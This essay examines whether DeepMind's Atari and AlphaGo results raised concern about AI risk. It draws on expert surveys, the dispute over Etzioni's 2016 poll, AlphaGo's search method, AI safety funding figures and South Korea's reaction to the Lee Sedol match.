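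Working on ambitious AI did not by itself make people afraid of it. Vicarious, another start-up Musk had invested in, offers a rough comparison. It was building learning-based AI, but when Popular Science asked how much effort it put into preventing a dangerous superintelligence, the magazine concluded that the subject was "simply not on their radar".

Both passages from Legg appear in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander was tired of articles that quoted Ng and LeCun as if they spoke for the whole field, so he listed prominent researchers who took the possibility of superintelligence or its dangers seriously. Besides Alan Turing and I. J. Good, he named ten, including Stuart Russell; Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the most advanced neural networks of the time; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook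 on reinforcement learning. Sutton had told the Puerto Rico conference that superintelligent machines "will not be under our control".

The list shows that some experts were concerned, but it does little for the idea that DeepMind's results alarmed them. At least six of the ten had taken up the subject before DeepMind existed:

- Russell raised it in his textbook in 1995.
- Hans Moravec had predicted that robots would replace people by the time Joy wrote his essay in 2000, and he welcomed the prospect.
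- Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision at Imperial College London, had taken the singularity "very seriously" since 2006.
- Legg and Steve Omohundro wrote about it in 2008.
- David McAllester discussed it as a member of the AAAI panel in 2009.

Alexander also thought the two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. He quoted LeCun as saying that even if an AI uprising is very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and establish guidelines, as biologists did before genetic engineering became common. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), a post on a personal blog, reports that Etzioni dismissed the popular fear of AI but signed FLI's mildly worded open letter, as did LeCun, Hinton and Bengio.

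Alexander thought the main question was when to start preparing. People who expected a sudden jump to superintelligence wanted the work done beforehand, and he doubted that most researchers had considered that possibility. He had help with the post from people at MIRI and FLI, who had an interest in showing that the field was on their side. But Bostrom, for one, had not relied on superintelligence arriving soon. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) makes the same point.

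### A poll from before the Atari preprint

Alexander picked researchers who were concerned, and the writers he was answering picked researchers who were not, so their lists cannot show how common either opinion was. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed whole groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They sent out their questions between November 2012 and May 2013, after the ImageNet result and before the Atari preprint. They asked when high-level machine intelligence would exist, defining it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked people to divide 100% among five possible outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

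| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
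| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought, because more than two fifths of the replies came from people who went to the AGI conferences. The most-cited authors are the best guide to expert opinion. They put the chance of catastrophe at 8%, which is still very high for a technology they were helping to build, and gave a further 13% to an outcome that was bad on balance.

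These numbers come from only 29 people, who may have replied because the subject interested them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of those who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the people who hadn't replied expected human-level AI much later, but three answers are too few to be sure.

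Some leading researchers in the poll already saw a real chance of catastrophe before DeepMind had published anything about Atari, so the Atari results did not cause that opinion. It does not seem to have depended on deep learning either. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, about 40% of those who replied chose neural networks, fewer than the 48% who chose cognitive science.

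The opinion was not new either. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial".

In 2016, 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences were invited to take part in a larger survey, and 352 replied, according to Slate Star Codex. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and that nearly half wanted more research on safety, while 11% thought the field already gave it too much priority. The earlier poll covered different groups and used a different kind of average, so the two surveys cannot show whether concern grew between 2013 and 2016.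 They do suggest that modest concern was common among researchers, even though the best-known ones sounded dismissive in the press.

### The quarrel over Etzioni's poll

Etzioni thought Bostrom's surveys had misrepresented the field, and he arranged his own. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a single question to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for people with a long record of important work in AI. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 replies:

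- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* recounts that he added the last two groups together and concluded that more than 92% of the Fellows placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

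Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked about one, and more than half of the most-cited authors who answered him put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher. Russell had told Etzioni "more than 25 years" and was annoyed that this counted as a lack of concern. He and Dafoe argued that, by the same logic, people should ignore climate change.

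They were right that a distant danger can still be serious, but they stretched the results by suggesting that "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable" would be an equally good headline. The answer "more than 25 years" covers everything from 2042 to the remote future, and one Fellow who disliked the choices wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never." Someone who expects superintelligence in several centuries could reasonably leave the problem to later generations.

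Etzioni answered in November that he and his critics agreed on several points, including that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. But he did not change his mind about the danger, and in 2018 he told an audience in Palm Springs that the case for worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. That claim seems to conflict with the surveys.

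### How much the experts' calm proves

Researchers had reasons unrelated to evidence to play down the danger, though this doesn't mean they were wrong. Some worked for companies that were selling AI, and many remembered when exaggerated hopes had led to funding cuts. "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades," LeCun wrote in 2013, and a prediction that AI will destroy humanity is also a claim that it will become extremely powerful. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggests ways to reduce them among researchers.

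Habit may have mattered more, since people who have seen decades of failed attempts at a problem may be slow to believe that someone has solved it. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that describing the content of a picture was one of the hardest things a machine could do, and that it would take another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed a program that could beat a professional at Go, LeCun, too, thought it unlikely that anyone had built one.

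Outsiders can also be frightened by results that insiders find ordinary. Bengio said that new programs "look magical" because people do not see the years of small improvements behind them. People then connect the programs with the science fiction they know. The experts' calm is therefore good evidence that people could understand the Atari results without being alarmed, but weaker evidence that the results did not alarm people who did not understand them. Few of those people, however, had heard of the results before April 2014.

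Researchers' attitudes did soften during this wave of concern. David Krueger, a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, commented in a discussion of the Bengio interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016), that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all "moved on this issue". Krueger had talked to Bengio about it several times. He did not say what changed their minds, but these conversations suggest that arguments from colleagues played a part, at least for Bengio.

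### After large language models

Progress in AI can alarm deep-learning researchers, as it did Hinton and Bengio in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and other large language models. Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Bengio began warning the same year that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct.

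Hinton had said in 2015 that people would probably be unable to control something more intelligent than themselves, and Bengio had agreed that the consequences were worth discussing, so neither man needed a completely new argument to become alarmed. They had stayed calm because they believed such machines were far off, and they gave up that belief because of the language models. If the Atari or ImageNet results had made dangerous AI seem close, we might expect a similar change in 2014, but there was none.

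A weakness of the comparison is that by 2023 both men had been hearing about AI risk for nearly ten years, from students, colleagues and the press. The language models may have alarmed them partly because the warnings of 2014 and 2015 had made the argument familiar, so an equally impressive program might have had less effect on them in 2013.

Bengio is somewhat more hopeful in 2026. In a February interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he described moving from deep anxiety to work on systems that are "safe by design", though he still thought AI might plan as well as people much sooner than many expect. Hinton has continued to warn that people could lose control. LeCun has not joined them. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the end of 2025 to start his own company, because he thinks language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. He made much the same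 objection to deep learning's admirers in February 2014, when he warned them about the brick wall.

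## What AlphaGo's victory in 2016 did to concern about AI

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, as tens of millions of people watched. Newspapers had by then been reporting warnings about AI for almost two years. If impressive results are enough to raise concern about AI risk, concern should have clearly risen over the following year.

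### The two matches

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, who was ranked 2 dan on a scale that goes up to 9. AlphaGo won 5–0 at DeepMind's London offices in October 2015. DeepMind kept the result private until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* was about to publish a paper on the program. Many observers still expected Lee Sedol, a 9 dan, to beat AlphaGo, and Lee predicted he would win by a landslide.

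AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March. In the second game it played a move that most professionals would not have considered. In the fourth, Lee played a move that nobody had foreseen. AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at 70%, but a few moves later the estimate fell sharply, and the program played badly until it lost.

About 60 million people watched the first game in Chinese, while the main English broadcast averaged about 80,000 viewers. The match also made the front page of the New York Times. Far more people therefore knew about AlphaGo than had heard of the Atari program by April 2014.

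### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce the search.

The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can concentrate on promising ones. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from human games, and it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then improved a copy by having it play against older versions of itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game the improved copy had played against itself.

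The tree search combines the two. AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest score:

Score = average result so far + bonus

The bonus is proportional to the policy network's probability divided by (1 + number of visits). Suppose, with invented numbers and a constant of 1, that move A has an average result of 0.52, a probability of 0.5 and 9 visits. Its score is 0.52 + 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.57. Move B has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.2 and 1 visit, so its score is 0.50 + 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.60. The search tries B next because it has visited B only once.

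When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from there to the end. It uses this average to update its estimate of each move that led to the position. After the last simulation, it plays the move it tried most often.

In some ways AlphaGo was closer than the Atari program to the machines in the argument about AI risk. The Atari program did badly at games that needed a long strategy, whereas AlphaGo learned from a reward that came only at the end of a game. AlphaGo also chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so expert commentators took some of its safe moves for mistakes. One of its creators said that "we have no idea what moves it will come up with".

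AlphaGo was less alarming in other respects. DeepMind built it for a single game, gave it the rules and first trained it on examples of human play. The Atari design had learned several games without being given the rules or human examples.

### Bostrom's forecast for Go

In a table of game-playing programs in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the human world champion "in about a decade" if they kept improving by about one dan a year. By 2012, the Zen series of programs had reached 6 dan on the amateur scale in fast games.

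The forecast pointed to about 2022, counting from the 2012 figures, or 2024, counting from the book's publication. AlphaGo beat Lee, who was not the top-ranked player, in 2016. In May 2017 a newer version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to none. The forecast was therefore five to eight years too late, depending on the starting date and the match.

Bostrom had only said what would happen if Go programs kept improving at the same rate, but they improved faster. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo won 86% of its games against Zen even after giving Zen four free moves at the start. One free move makes up for roughly one amateur rank, so AlphaGo was more than four ranks ahead, a gain that would have taken more than four years at the old rate. The typeset pages of the 2016 paperback are dated 2 February, six days after DeepMind's announcement, but still contain the old forecast.

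Many other people were surprised. Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought such a victory was at least ten years away. I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, had predicted in 1965 that Go would be harder to program than chess. AlphaGo's victory is a good test because it was famous and came much earlier than expected.

Bostrom's public reaction was calm, even though his own forecast had just turned out to be years too slow. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016), a repost of a January news article, quotes him as calling the technology "very much continuous" with the work of the previous several years. He thought the victory was a good occasion to consider how far AI had come and where it was going, but his argument had never depended on superintelligence arriving soon.

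### Interest in AI and worry about AI

The match made people more interested in AI. According to *Learning to Play*, AI "shot to prominence" and reporters asked researchers about everything from self-driving cars to the future of the human race. Film-makers produced a documentary, and enthusiasts wrote guides to building similar programs.

Some of the coverage was fearful. The physicist Gleiser, in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, complained of "near-apocalyptic hubris" in the news and corrected the claim that Lee was the best player in the world. *Us vs. Them* (2017), a paper on fear of AI, uses the match as its case study and describes a mixture of awe and "a great deal of fear" at human-like technology.

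Experts who commented on the match disagreed about what it meant. Stuart Russell said that AI methods were "progressing much faster than expected" and that this made the long-term outcome more urgent. This is direct evidence that AlphaGo strengthened someone's concern, but Russell had given GiveWell a similar reason for concern in February 2014. Richard Sutton thought people should pay attention but not be scared. The French AI researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia saw no reason to speak of fears and thought the result raised hopes for health and space exploration. Ken Jennings, one of the *Jeopardy!* champions who had lost to IBM's Watson, wrote about the tens of millions of people whose jobs machines might take.

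Leading researchers who had been calm about AI risk mostly stayed calm. On the day of the first game, Andrew Ng repeated his remark about overpopulation on Mars. None of the AAAI Fellows who answered Etzioni's poll that month expected superintelligence within ten years. Some may have answered before the match ended, but Fan Hui's defeat had already been public for more than a month.

Studies of newspaper coverage are too coarse to show how the match affected concern about AI. The yearly counts by Fast and Horvitz end two months after it, so they cannot separate its effect from that of the earlier warnings. According to *My Boss the Computer* (2021), a later study by Ouchchy and colleagues found that media coverage of AI ethics was enthusiastic in 2014 and had become more critical and balanced by 2018. The most prominent issue was privacy, so the more critical tone may not reflect concern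 about machines escaping human control.

The 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, suggests that a game can change what people write about AI without causing widespread concern. Fast and Horvitz found that chess was among the keywords most closely tied to AI articles in the late 1990s, but the match wasn't followed by a series of warnings about AI risk like those of 2014. Bill Joy's essay came three years later and had other causes.

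### Money, organisations and research after the match

Timelines Wiki lists several developments in AI safety in 2016, most of which grew out of events in earlier years. The table also includes the new Cambridge centre and FLI's grants.

| Development in 2016 | What was already under way before March |
|---|---|
| Research projects paid for by FLI | FLI chose the projects in July 2015 |
| More grants from Open Philanthropy | It had made AI risk a priority in March 2015 |
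| Safety work at OpenAI | Its founders had launched it in December 2015, partly because of worry about AI |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on preventing accidents | Dario Amodei, one of its authors, had discussed MIRI's strategy in 2013 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell | Russell had proposed a research framework in February 2014 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge | Cambridge had announced it in December 2015 |
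| Partnership on AI, formed by large technology companies | Unclear; Hassabis was trying to convene a shared board that spring |
| The Obama administration's work on AI policy | Unclear |

Most of the people behind these projects were already worried before the match, so it cannot have first drawn them to the subject. But their earlier interest does not prove that they had already planned a particular paper or centre, and AlphaGo may have helped Russell to attract support or made Amodei's colleagues keener to write. The two unclear cases concern AI policy in general. The White House report of October 2016 concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

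Spending followed a similar pattern. AI Impacts estimated that organisations trying to reduce the risk from superintelligence spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Spending therefore almost doubled in 2015, the year before the match, and doubled in 2016.

More than a third of the increase in spending in 2016 came from university projects, funded mostly by grants that FLI awarded in 2015. AI Impacts assumed that the university researchers spent nothing until 2016, because universities take months to process grants. Part of the increase therefore comes from that assumption rather than from AlphaGo's victory.

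Companies account for a little over a quarter of the increase. AlphaGo could most easily have made a difference here, since a company that has just beaten every forecast may take the safety of its future systems more seriously. But most of DeepMind's new safety researchers arrived at the very end of 2016. Several key researchers also moved from charities and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, where salaries were higher, so the figures rose more than the amount of work did.

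*A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post that counts AI safety events by year, dates the field's rapid growth to 2015–2017. The writer warns that the yearly counts reflect how many events the collection happens to include, but the order is still informative, because growth began before AlphaGo's first public match against a professional.

US government funding for AI research barely changed at first. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* puts the most relevant category of National Science Foundation spending at $194.6 million in 2015 and an estimated $194.9 million in 2016. Public budgets change slowly, so these figures are weak evidence of how impressed American officials were by AlphaGo.

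### South Korea and China

The clearest response came from South Korea, where Go is popular and Lee was a national hero. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quotes a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent who recalled a gloomy night after a defeat, when many people drank. According to Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future*, Koreans had thought of AI as something faceless from films, and the match made it personal. They asked whether people could control AI and whether it would take their jobs.

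On 17 March, two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced it would invest 1 trillion won (about $860 million) in AI over five years. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* describes support for a research institute set up by private companies. President Park Geun-hye also announced a council to coordinate research and called for faster innovation to build new industries and create jobs.

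Officials had probably started designing the programme before the match, since two days would hardly have been enough for one of this size. But the match still seems to have changed their priorities. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that the government had not paid much attention to AI before the match, and that investing in it had since become a popular catchphrase. The effect lasted. The president's introduction to the Government of the Republic of Korea's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019) mentions AlphaGo's victory over Lee and suggests that it may have been just the beginning.

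South Korea therefore responded to the fear of falling behind by deciding to build more AI, whereas someone worried about AI risk might have wanted governments to slow the technology down or pay for research on controlling it. Within weeks a Chinese team also planned to challenge AlphaGo with its own program, according to Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google’s AlphaGo* (2016).

Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as harmless. Some Chinese players were alarmed at first, but they were worried about the future of Go. MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* describes a teacher, Jianlun Qian, who feared that AI would kill the game when Lee lost. By the time Ke Jie lost a year later, Qian was thinking about how to use AI in his teaching.

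### How AlphaGo changed people's views

Not everyone who says AlphaGo changed their view of AI means that it made them fear AI. When Lee retired in 2019, he said it was because he could never be the best while AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He was describing a lost ambition, and during the match he had insisted that the loss was his own and not humanity's.

The match gave Hassabis reason for optimism. In a conversation at Stanford transcribed by McDowell (2026), he called AlphaGo "maybe the start of the modern AI era". He had been waiting for an AI to come up with something new, and AlphaGo's original strategies persuaded him that the methods were ready for science. His team began AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as soon as it returned from Seoul. In the same conversation Hassabis warned of a "race to the bottom" between AI companies, but his concerns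 about AI predate the match, since he had warned Musk about superintelligence four years earlier.

Musk may be a partial exception, since he wrote his anxious emails about DeepMind shortly after the news about Fan Hui. But he had been worried for years, so AlphaGo could at most have made him more worried.

### What the comparison can show

The main weakness of AlphaGo's victory as a test is that concern was already high. By March 2016, thousands of researchers had signed FLI's letter, the best-known donors had given money, and most newspaper readers interested in AI had probably come across the argument. Many of the people who could be persuaded may already have been, so even a very alarming result might have added few supporters.

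On the other hand, AlphaGo should have raised concern about AI risk more easily than the Atari program. In early 2014, a reader impressed by a game-playing program would have had to work out the danger alone or find one of a few obscure institutes. In 2016, the same reader could turn to a well-known book, several famous people and organisations that welcomed donations. Yet most of the visible reaction to AlphaGo was curiosity, national ambition or worry about jobs.

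The effect could also have been slow. Students who watched the match may have chosen to study AI safety and entered the field years later, so a count of grants and centres in 2016 would not include them. The possibility of a slow effect matters less for judging the Atari results, because they could explain the warnings of April 2014 only if they had an effect within four months.

AlphaGo was far more famous and more surprising than the Atari program, yet it produced little new concern about AI risk. The little-read paper on seven Atari games is therefore unlikely to have produced much. Results of a different kind can alarm people more, as language models did with Hinton and Bengio in 2023, but AlphaGo is the closer comparison because it and the Atari program both came from DeepMind and only played games.
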